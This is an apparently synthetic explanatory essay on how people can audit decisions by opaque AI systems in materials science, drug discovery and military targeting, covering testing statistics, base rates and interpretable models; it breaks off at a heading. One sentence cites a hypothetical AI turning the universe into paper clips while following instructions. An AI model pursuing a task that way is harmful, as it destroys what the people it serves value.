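# Human Ability to Audit Decisions Made by Opaque AI Systems in Materials Design, Drug Discovery and Weapons

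## What it means to audit an opaque system's decision

Chemists, drug developers and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to choose among more possibilities than people could examine one by one. A system may propose a crystal that nobody has yet made, a molecule that might treat a disease, or a person or building to attack. These systems are often opaque, meaning that the people responsible for their choices cannot trace how they get from input to output. Those people may still be able to audit the choices. An audit checks a decision or system against a stated standard. The auditor must be independent enough to find fault and able to have the decision rejected or changed.

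The problem predates current AI systems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) asked how people can evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. He had in mind ordinary simulations, in which people had written every line of code. Machine learning made his question harder, because a model's output depends mostly on parameters that are set by training rather than written by people.

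*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that machines do not decide anything and merely execute processes. An auditor can set that dispute aside and count any output as a decision if a person acts on it, or if a machine acts on it without human approval.

### From input to output

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines a model as a fixed function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers learned from earlier data during training. For a neural network, training typically begins with random parameters, compares the network's outputs with known answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the parameters stop changing, and the trained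 network uses them to compute predictions by arithmetic.

The perceptron, a simple network from the 1950s, shows the arithmetic at its smallest. It multiplies each input by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products, and returns 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{output} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 > t$$

Suppose a perceptron selects molecules for testing based on three yes-or-no facts, with invented weights: whether the molecule dissolves in water (weight 2), contains a group of atoms known to be toxic (weight −3), and resembles an existing drug (weight 1). The threshold is 2. A soluble, drug-like molecule scores 3 and passes if it lacks the toxic group, but scores 0 and fails if it has it. Anyone can follow the whole calculation and object to it, for instance by arguing that it gives solubility too little weight.

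A modern network stacks many such units in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A person with the weights and the input could in theory still repeat the arithmetic. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, grants that for a smaller network one could trace every unit's response to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. That person would still not know why the network got the image right, or how much each unit contributed. The numbers in the middle layers have no labels like "dissolves in water", and they may correspond to nothing that a specialist would recognise. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes this point about the features that networks construct from scientific data. Humphreys illustrates the problem with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer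 that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

The same gap exists one step earlier, in training. Researchers who have the learning algorithm, its settings, the training data and the source code have a complete description of how the weights will change, according to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026). They still have few principled rules for choosing starting weights that will produce the behaviour they want, and often guess. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it has learned. The second is more troubling for an auditor, because a developer can describe the training procedure perfectly without knowing which pattern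 in the data now drives the output.

### Why a system is opaque, and to whom

A system can be opaque because a company or ministry keeps its code and data secret, or because the person examining them lacks the training to read them. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in an influential 2016 paper, called the second kind opacity as technical illiteracy. Burrell also described a third kind, which defeats even the developers, and traced it to a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the scale at which people reason. Each kind needs a different remedy. A court order or a contract clause can end secrecy, and an inspectorate can hire experts, but neither helps with a network that its own developers cannot understand.

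One system can be opaque to different people for different reasons. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a person affected by an automated decision often cannot find out how it was made, while an expert may not know what pattern a learning system has picked up. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the person looking at it.

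Wood and Rebera further divide opacity to experts into two kinds. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it were it smaller or changed less often. For example, developers who retrain a model every few weeks may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it, for example because nobody can identify what its layers mean. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every system trained on large data sets is opaque in both ways. Their case for opacity in practice is easy to accept, but their case for opacity in principle rests largely on the fact that training sets part of such a system's program without anyone necessarily knowing which parts came from the data. This shows that people do not know which parts those are, but it does not show that they could not find out.

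Humphreys's definitions contain a similar contrast. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially so if that person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises a dilemma about what counts as an element. If the elements are large chunks of the computation, scientists can know them, and the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This notion is more useful for auditing, because an auditor with a deadline wants to know how much work it will take to find a reason to trust the output.

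Creel adds that a person may lack any of three kinds of knowledge about the same system: the rule that the program as a whole carries out (functional transparency), how the code carries it out (structural transparency), and what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware with particular data (run transparency). Reading the code cannot supply the third kind. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data even when the program has no errors. Creel also reports that scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, and the differences between the results led them to coding errors that their colleagues had missed when inspecting the code.

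### The model, the decision and the subject matter

People who say they want to understand an AI system's choice may want to understand the model, this one decision, or the part of the world that the decision concerns. They can understand one of these without the others. One example, which Creel uses for a related purpose, is the economist Ray Fair's model of elections, which predicts that the party in power will win again if the economy is strong. Anyone can grasp the model and see why it yields a given forecast, but the correlation does not explain why voters behave this way. Fair's critics held that without an account of the causes, the model was not a satisfying theory.

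Conversely, a chemist who has made and measured a predicted compound may understand very well why the crystal is stable but have no idea why the network ranked it above ten thousand others. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, stops scientists from learning about the world through the model, and that opacity as such does not. According to the summary of Sullivan's account in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026), until scientists reduce this uncertainty, the model offers only an explanation of how the phenomenon could possibly come about.

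A person can also understand a single decision without understanding the model as a whole. Creel gives the example of a program in which a person can trace only one path, where a faulty input immediately triggers an error message. Being able to trace that path doesn't make the program transparent. Similarly, a good account of why a network rejected one molecule is no evidence about its decision on the next molecule.

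### Audit, oversight, approval and explanation

An auditor may not need any of these kinds of understanding. Wood and Rebera describe a security service whose opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviewer looks at the video footage, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The reviewer does not know why the system erred, but has a standard (whether the person is armed), evidence other than the system's verdict, and the power to stop what comes next. The review is therefore an audit, though a weak one, of a single decision. It would be weaker if the footage were misleading, because the same fault would then affect both the reviewer and the system.

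A reviewer who has no footage, only a button marked "confirm", is giving approval, which is permission to proceed and may involve no check at all. Engineers call a human "in the loop" when a system must wait for such permission, and "on the loop" when the system proceeds while someone who can intervene watches. The second arrangement is oversight, continuing supervision that may or may not include audits. Wood and Rebera warn that neither arrangement ensures control, because the person may understand the system poorly, be too slow, or suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other available evidence should have led them to reject it.

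Their remedy is to train people of good character and practical judgment, whose sense of a situation can't be fully written down as rules. That may well improve oversight, but it fits less easily with auditing, because a judgment that nobody can spell out is hard to check against a stated standard and hard for anyone else to review later.

Explaining a decision is also different from auditing it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), following the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues, defines an AI explanation as an attempt to convey the internal state or logic that leads to a decision. The paper calls an explanation good when it fits the recipient's mental model. An explanation can help an auditor, but it is not a means of rejecting a decision, and fitting the recipient's beliefs does not prove it true. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms to account, makes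 a similar criticism of transparency, that people sometimes treat being able to see a system as equivalent to knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

### Four routes to a verdict

Testing is the most direct way to audit a decision. An output check tests one result, such as by making a predicted compound and measuring it in a laboratory. Behavioural testing runs the system on many chosen cases to estimate how often and where it fails. Both need ground truth, which is the correct answer from a source that does not depend on the system. Interpretability is the attempt to understand how the system works internally, by building a model simple enough to read, attaching an explanation afterwards, or searching a network for the parts that cause its outputs. Documentation records the data, the versions, the tests and the people who signed off, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened.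 In institutional review, a body such as a drug regulator or a military legal office examines the case and can refuse permission.

Philosophers have argued longest over whether to test an opaque system or look inside it. In a 2004 book that Creel quotes, Humphreys advised scientists who cannot remove opacity to stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a similar view, that scientists can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings. People do rely on instruments whose mechanism they could not describe. Creel answers that scientists need transparency to give explanations and to detect artifacts, by which she means unwanted behaviour that the designers did not expect. Her second reason is strong when a result can be verified only by more computation, which she says is often the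 case, but it loses much of its force when somebody can make what the system proposes and measure it.

Testing also has a weakness called distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. A system that recognises vehicles in summer may fail in snow. Materials and drug researchers create this shift almost deliberately, because they want to find compounds unlike those already known, so a good score on known compounds is weaker evidence that the system will work on new ones. In war, the opponent has good reason to cause the shift through disguise or a change of habits.

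### A crystal, a molecule and a target

How much auditing matters depends on what happens when the system is wrong. One network might predict that an arrangement of atoms forms a stable crystal, another might propose a molecule to block a protein involved in a disease, and a military system might flag a man in a moving car as an enemy fighter.

| | Predicted crystal | Proposed molecule | Nominated target |
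|---|---|---|---|
| Usual role of the output | Ranks candidates for the laboratory | Ranks candidates for the laboratory | Puts someone forward for attack; in an autonomous weapon, may start the attack |
| Ground truth | Exists: make the compound and measure it | Exists in stages, from test tube to patients | Partial: facts about identity and conduct, if anyone can gather them |
| When it arrives | Often within days to months | Weeks for a first assay, years for a clinical trial | Sometimes before the strike, often late or never |
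| Who bears an error | The laboratory and its funders | The developer, later trial volunteers and patients | The people hit and those near them |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, at the cost of time and materials | Mostly, until people take the drug | No |

The networks in the first two columns usually produce a ranking. Testing a bad candidate near the top wastes an experiment but reveals the mistake. It is harder to notice when the network has ranked a good candidate at the bottom, because that candidate is never tested. Creel describes an extreme case from particle physics. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register 600 million collisions each second, and algorithms keep about 100 of them. Nobody can later inspect the rest, and some physicists called the prospect of an opaque network making that selection a nightmare.

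A weapon's target differs in kind from a material or a drug candidate, because whether to attack it is partly a judgment that no laboratory can measure. Müller lists "target identified and engaged" as one possible output of automated decision systems, but an audit would have to separate identification from engagement. A check like the one on the unarmed suspect remains possible if a person reviews the identification before the attack and has both evidence and time. Wood and Rebera point out that an autonomous weapon may operate beyond the range of its operator's connection, where nobody can halt a mistaken attack. They also note that a system may correctly identify a combatant but miss the facts that bear on whether anyone should attack him. Even perfect knowledge of who was in the car would therefore settle only part of the standard.

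Some hold that people should judge an opaque system by its results, as they would an instrument. Others hold that nobody should rely on a consequential decision unless someone can understand the model directly or get a sound explanation of what it did. A third view is that audits should focus on the organisation behind the system, because outsiders can examine its records and procedures even when they can't understand the model. The most restrictive view is that human checking fails too often to justify some uses, which should therefore be limited.

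The disagreement is largely about questions of fact. Is ground truth available early enough, and from cases similar enough to those in use, for test results to be enough to justify the decision? Do explanations show what the model actually computed? Do people catch the system's errors when that is their job? Do official and independent reviews, as institutions conduct them in practice, find faults and change what happens next?

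## The case for judging a system by its test results

People who would judge an opaque system by its results often point to medicine, where doctors have frequently known that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it does so remains uncertain. Theories have also led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, until a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more lung cancer and died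 at a higher rate than those who didn't take them.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued from this history that doctors using medical AI should put accuracy ahead of explainability wherever they poorly understand the underlying causes. As Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, London reasons that less accurate systems lead to harm, such as missed diseases and needless tests, which doctors have a duty to prevent.

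A structural engineer can work out from well-established mechanics whether a bridge will hold, and can reasonably expect a program to justify its design in the same terms. Drug developers can rely much less on theory. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although each had a theory behind it.

A well-known case seems to count against this view. Models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care and the extra care saved them. Using the rating to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Defenders of testing answer that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the danger came from using it for a decision it had not been tested on. That is a fair answer, but the researchers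 noticed the problem because they could read one of their models, and a good accuracy score would not have alerted them.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a general form that they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people may believe a system's result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, an imaginary system called "dose-AI" calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff with good evidence that dose-AI is reliable may trust its dose, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

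The evidence can take four forms. Developers can compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, vary the model to see whether a result depends on an arbitrary choice in its construction, look at how well similar methods have worked before, and ask experts. Expert judgment partly serves to catch systems that pass tests for bad reasons. Buijsman's example is a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but it would not count as reliable because experts have good grounds to deny that the shape of a face indicates criminality.

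Durán and Jongsma also argue that looking inside a system does not remove the need for trust. If a second program explains a skin-cancer classifier by colouring the parts of the image that mattered most, the doctor needs a reason to believe the coloured image, and the second program may be just as opaque as the classifier. This is a good objection to relying on an untested explanation, but it does not apply to a model simple enough for the doctor to read in full. Durán and Jongsma would still accept transparency as one more sign of reliability.

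Defenders of judging a system by its test results do not claim that a reliable result tells a doctor what to do. If a system predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, some doctors will give antibiotics immediately, while others may trust the prediction just as much but wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the defenders' reasoning compelling but still see grounds for fear. The first they discuss is this gap between a justified belief and a justified action.

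### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

Human reasoning is opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that a loan officer can give reasons for refusing an applicant when the real cause was a bad impression in the first few seconds. People also invent reasons after the fact without knowing it. In experiments on "choice blindness", psychologists asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Young (2022) reports that, according to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people worry more about algorithms because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide.

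Zerilli and colleagues conclude that regulators may be setting an unrealistically high standard for machines. They still support some form of legal right to explanations, but they think a machine's explanation should resemble the reasons one official gives another and need not describe the network's internal workings. Their position therefore only partly supports relying on test results alone.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the argument in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and if so, nobody should worry that they are not more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise because the hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same from one person to the next, change slowly, and are fairly safe, while those of AI systems vary with their data, design and goals. Hill's extreme example is a system that turns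 the universe into paper clips while carrying out its instructions, which no person would do, however opaque their mind. A more ordinary worry is that AI systems will discriminate, and hide it, in new ways.

Hill's point also affects how much anyone can learn from a test. An examiner can license a driver after a short road test because people who can handle a roundabout can usually handle other junctions. Someone testing a neural network has no such background knowledge about it. If enough testing is feasible, this could be a reason to test the network far more thoroughly rather than to demand transparency.

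Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard on different grounds. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor sent a false reading. An explanation that the system "believed" the plane was climbing would leave out the reliance on a single sensor, which engineers needed to know about to prevent another crash. People can also redesign an algorithm far more easily than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people are more responsible for what algorithms do and should, by default, hold algorithms to a higher standard.

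The argument from responsibility is persuasive, but the crash less clearly supports the case for transparency in machine learning. The stability system was conventional software, so engineers could trace the fault to a design choice. They could also have exposed the fault by testing the system with a simulated broken sensor.

Another reply is that giving a reason can influence a person's later decisions. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for inexperience will face criticism if she ignores inexperience in the next applicant, so she has a motive to make her stated reason true from then on. Similarly, in follow-up studies of choice blindness, people who had defended a photograph they had not chosen tended to choose that face when asked again. A separate program that explains a network's output has no such influence on the network. Even an invented reason may therefore be a better guide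 to a person's later decisions than a plausible explanation is to a network's.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks specialists are the better comparison. People who leave their homes because forecasters predict a hurricane act reasonably, even if they could not follow the forecasters' reasoning. Ross suggests that transparency serves mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, which people might establish in other ways. This is probably the most helpful comparison for defenders of testing, but other meteorologists can follow a forecaster's reasoning and object to it, while an opaque network may have no such peers. Its track record would then have to provide the assurance that in a human profession comes partly from colleagues' criticism.

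### How many clean tests are enough?

Even if opacity does not disqualify a system, someone still has to show that it is reliable. A claim that it works "most of the time" could mean 60% of cases or 99.99%, so an auditor needs a specific success rate.

Suppose a team tests a system on $n$ cases and finds no failures. The true failure rate, $p$, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent and representative of those in use, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The team can then ask how high $p$ could be while still giving a clean run 5% of the time:

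$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small $p$ the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound because a team that used this method repeatedly would set it too low at most 5% of the time.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a system that just met that bound could still fail a hundred times in a million uses. A single failure in the first 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

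Defenders of testing can reply that a system often only has to do better than the alternative. Suppose doctors get 5% of some type of case wrong. About 60 trials without an error would then be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the system does better. The number of tests needed depends on how rare failures have to be, which depends on how much damage each one does.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a team tests a vehicle-recognition system on 300 photographs that are actually 30 frames from each of ten videos. If the system recognises a vehicle in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next. In the worst case the team has only ten independent trials, and ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate.

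### When most of the selections are wrong

A system can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of what it selects. In an invented example, a model screens 10,000 candidate molecules, of which 1% are active against a disease. It finds 90% of the active molecules and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so only 90 of the 585 molecules it flags are active.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
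| Active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Inactive | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged molecules are active, or about 15%. There are so many inactive molecules that wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces far more false positives than true ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because the model classifies about 95% of all the molecules correctly, while a useless program that flagged nothing would get about 99% right.

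A 15% hit rate could be an excellent result for a laboratory. To find 90 active molecules, chemists would have to test about 9,000 picked at random, but only 585 picked by the model. If the same numbers described people flagged as enemy fighters, 495 of the 585 would not be fighters.

The proportion of active molecules in the test set also matters. If the developers had tested the same model on 5,000 active and 5,000 inactive molecules, it would have flagged 4,500 active and 250 inactive ones, and about 95% of its selections would have been right. A customer who saw only that figure would expect 95% in use and get 15%, even though the model's error rates had not changed.

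The ten missed molecules are hard to find. A laboratory could test a random sample of the rejects, but only about one in 940 is active, so a sample of 300 would contain no active molecules about 73% of the time.

### What the argument assumes

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases in use. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Defenders of testing would, much like drug regulators, approve a system only for the tasks and populations it was tested on. They would also use data from several places and run stress tests, which look for conditions that make the system fail, such as blurred images or unfamiliar families of molecules.

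A stress test can show the conditions in which an average failure rate is misleading, but it cannot give a failure rate for normal use, because the testers chose the cases for being difficult. Testers also have to think of a condition before they can test it. Buijsman describes how Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway, a hazard few people would have thought to list.

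Judging a system by its test results also requires ground truth. Developers commonly test medical systems against labels that people supplied. If 2% of those labels are wrong, even a huge test can't establish a failure rate far below 2%. If the system has learned the labellers' mistakes, the test will count those mistakes as successes. The usual solution is to check against evidence more reliable than opinion, such as a biopsy or a measurement of the compound, but such evidence may not be available after an air strike.

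The comparison with aspirin is weakest when a model changes. The tablet in a pharmacy contains the same substance as the tablet in the trial, but a developer can retrain a model overnight. The count of clean trials then restarts at zero, unless there is reason to think that the old results carry over. A company that retrains its model every month and can check 300 cases a month will never get its bound on the failure rate much below 1%. Freezing the model between tests solves this but slows improvement.

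A frozen model can still become less accurate as conditions change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Defenders therefore recommend monitoring after release. Monitoring requires a continuing supply of correct answers to check predictions against, and using the system can make those answers misleading. If doctors treat a patient because the system predicts a decline, and the patient stays well, the record may show a false alarm even though the treatment prevented the decline.

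Buijsman objects that defenders of testing measure the accuracy of the system rather than the accuracy of the decisions made with it. The two can differ because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. Defenders can meet this objection by testing the person and the system together and comparing the results with existing practice. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results, nobody can object to it on grounds of outcomes, but he doubts that this will be easy to achieve. He also argues that opacity makes mistakes harder to correct. Testing helps less with this problem, because a low failure rate is of little use to a patient who believes that the system got her case wrong and wants to know what to challenge.

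Finally, somebody has to be willing to accept failures while the evidence accumulates, though staged release limits their number. After $n$ cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as $3/n$, so the next $n$ cases could include about three failures on average. This upper limit stays at about three per stage if the developer doubles the number of cases each time and continues only if there were no failures. It rises to about thirty if each new stage is ten times as large as the whole record so far.

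Three failures in a materials laboratory may waste three syntheses. Drug developers take a more serious risk, but their volunteers have consented and doctors monitor them. A weapon that fails three times may attack the wrong people each time. Armed forces can move the early stages of testing into simulations and exercises, where mistakes need not kill anyone, but a clean record there puts a bound on the failure rate only under those conditions.

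## The case for reading or explaining the model

The Molecular Transformer is a neural network that predicts what a chemical reaction will produce. On a standard set of reactions from US patents, its first answer is right 90% of the time. In *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021) looked at how it handles a reaction that attaches a new group of atoms to a benzene ring, a hexagon of carbon atoms. If the ring already carries one group, that group largely determines where the new one goes. A fluorine atom directs it mostly to the opposite corner, called the para position. Some other groups direct it to the meta position, two corners away.

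Given a ring with a fluorine atom, the network correctly predicted the para product. But when Kovács and colleagues calculated how much each part of the input had contributed to this prediction, they found that the fluorine had contributed almost nothing. When they replaced the fluorine with groups that favour the meta position, the network still predicted para. Para products were so common in the training data that always answering "para" would have been right about 98% of the time. The researchers also trained the network on artificial data with equal numbers of para and meta products, and it learned to predict both. When 99% of the products were para, it never learned to predict meta.

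Good test scores can hide a wrong rule like this one, as people who want to look inside opaque systems argue, and that is hard to dispute. But a chemist who thought of trying meta-directing groups would have exposed the fault without looking inside, so these advocates go too far when they say that only a view of the system's reasoning can reveal such a rule before it causes a failure. Still, the calculation showed the researchers which atom to replace, and an ordinary test set would probably not have helped. When they split the patent reactions randomly in half, 78% of the reactions in the test half had a product similar to one in the training half.

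Supporters of looking inside disagree about whether to replace opaque models, explain their outputs afterwards or take them apart.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use a readable model, whose whole calculation a person can follow, rather than an opaque model with a separate explanation. If the explanation always matched the opaque model, people could use the explanation alone. Because it does not always match, it is sometimes wrong, and a person reading it may not know when.

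An explanation may also reproduce a model's outputs but misdescribe how it calculates them. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model of the scores. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simpler model could have depended on race even if COMPAS never used it directly.

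Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of a typo, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one.

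The list looks like something a person made up, but an algorithm found it by searching for the rules that minimise

$$\text{fraction of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much a rule must improve accuracy for the algorithm to add it. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the rule must correct at least 1% of the cases.

Algorithms can build points tables in a similar way. Rudin describes a table that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds one point for being 18 to 24 and one for having at least two prior arrests, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. Two more items concern past arrests. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. Anyone can redo the sum, and a lawyer can argue that an item doesn't belong in it.

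An additive model replaces the fixed points with curves:

$$\text{score} = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3) + \dots$$

Each curve shows how one input changes the score. The curve for age might fall steeply until 30 and then flatten out, which a single weight for age could not represent. An auditor can plot each curve and question any that look wrong. However, a basic additive model cannot represent cases where one input's effect depends on another input. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that these models lose accuracy on data dominated by such interactions, although they remain competitive with neural networks on data arranged in tables.

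In materials science, a readable model can be a short formula. Perovskites are a family of crystals, some of them useful in solar cells, that contain two kinds of positive ion, A and B, and a negative ion, X, in the ratio ABX₃. Many compounds with this ratio form other structures. Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *New tolerance factor to predict the stability of perovskite oxides and halides*, used an algorithm that combines basic quantities into a huge number of candidate formulas and selects the one that best separates perovskites from the rest. *Achievements, challenges, and future prospects for industrialization of perovskite solar cells* gives the result, which is equivalent to

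$$\tau = \frac{r_X}{r_B} + \frac{n_A\, s}{\ln s} - n_A^2$$

where $r$ is the radius of an ion, $s$ is the radius of A divided by that of B, and $n_A$ is the charge of ion A. If A is larger than B and $\tau$ is below 4.18, the formula predicts a perovskite. For calcium titanate, with radii of 1.34, 0.605 and 1.40 ångströms for calcium, titanium and oxygen and a charge of 2 on calcium, $\tau$ is about 3.9. The prediction is correct, since this is the mineral that gave perovskites their name. If a chemist replaces the calcium with magnesium, which has a radius of about 0.89, $\tau$ rises to 5.9, and magnesium titanate does indeed form a different structure.

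The formula gave the right answer for 92% of the 576 compounds that Bartel and colleagues had experimental data for. With it, a chemist can see why a compound passed or failed and how far it was from the threshold. Its accuracy still depends on the data behind it. Bartel and colleagues used oxides and halides, and *ML-guided screening of chalcogenide perovskites as solar energy materials (2026)* derives a new formula for a family that includes sulfides.

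Readers of a model also have to recognise a wrong rule when they see one. Doctors could tell that the pneumonia model's rule about asthma was odd because they already knew a lot about the disease. A chemist who sees the logarithm of a ratio of two radii in a formula may have no comparable knowledge to judge it by.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, though many researchers assume it must be. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team gained much more by reading its models, which helped it find and correct errors in the data.

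Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, offers a mathematical reason to expect this. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If the best model is $f^*$, researchers can define the set of good models as

$$\{\, f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

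where $\varepsilon$ is a small loss of accuracy that they are willing to accept. When chance strongly affects the outcome, as it does in predicting who will be arrested, no model can do very well and this set is large. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so a large set probably includes some simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, reports that on tabular data a single decision tree about five questions deep can often match a model that combines many trees.

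The argument depends on the data being noisy, and Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, where the right answer is not a matter of chance. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. The same is largely true of a clear image of a tank, and of a crystal whose stability follows from its structure. So there is less reason to expect a readable substitute for a network that recognises targets or predicts stable crystals than for a court's risk score. Drug screening may fall in between, because measurements of a molecule's effect on living cells are noisy.

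The perovskite formula shows that a readable model can sometimes do well even when the data contain little noise, at least on a narrow question. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) reports a broader test on nine data sets, six of them about materials. It compared neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, with straight-line models that used a single input. When the test cases were a random sample of the data, the straight-line models had twice the average error of the opaque models. The researchers then grouped similar cases and tested the models on groups left out of the training data, which is closer to the search for new materials. In these tests, the straight-line models had only 5% more error on average and were more accurate than the opaque models in about 40% of the comparisons.

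This suggests that much of an opaque model's advantage can disappear under distribution shift. But the researchers used default settings and a small neural network with one hidden layer, so a better-tuned network might have kept more of its lead. Some of the straight lines may also be hard to interpret. To find the single input for each line, a program generated 500,000 candidates by multiplying powers of up to five quantities, without requiring the units to make sense, so a person can easily follow a line without knowing what its input means.

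Poor results from one readable model do not show that a team needs an opaque one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking among them on classification tasks. The study did not include opaque models, so it does not measure how much accuracy a team loses by choosing a readable one. It also found that methods searching for very compact models take much longer to train.

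Rudin also proposes two rules for regulators. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The milder rule seems easy to justify even to someone who doubts that readable models will usually perform as well, because an auditor would learn how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds.

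For images, Rudin suggests making the network itself partly readable. One design compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and adds up the similarities to classify the new photograph. A person can see which comparisons counted and how much. They still can't see why the network scores two heads as similar, because its hidden layers compute the similarity.

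### Explaining one output after the fact

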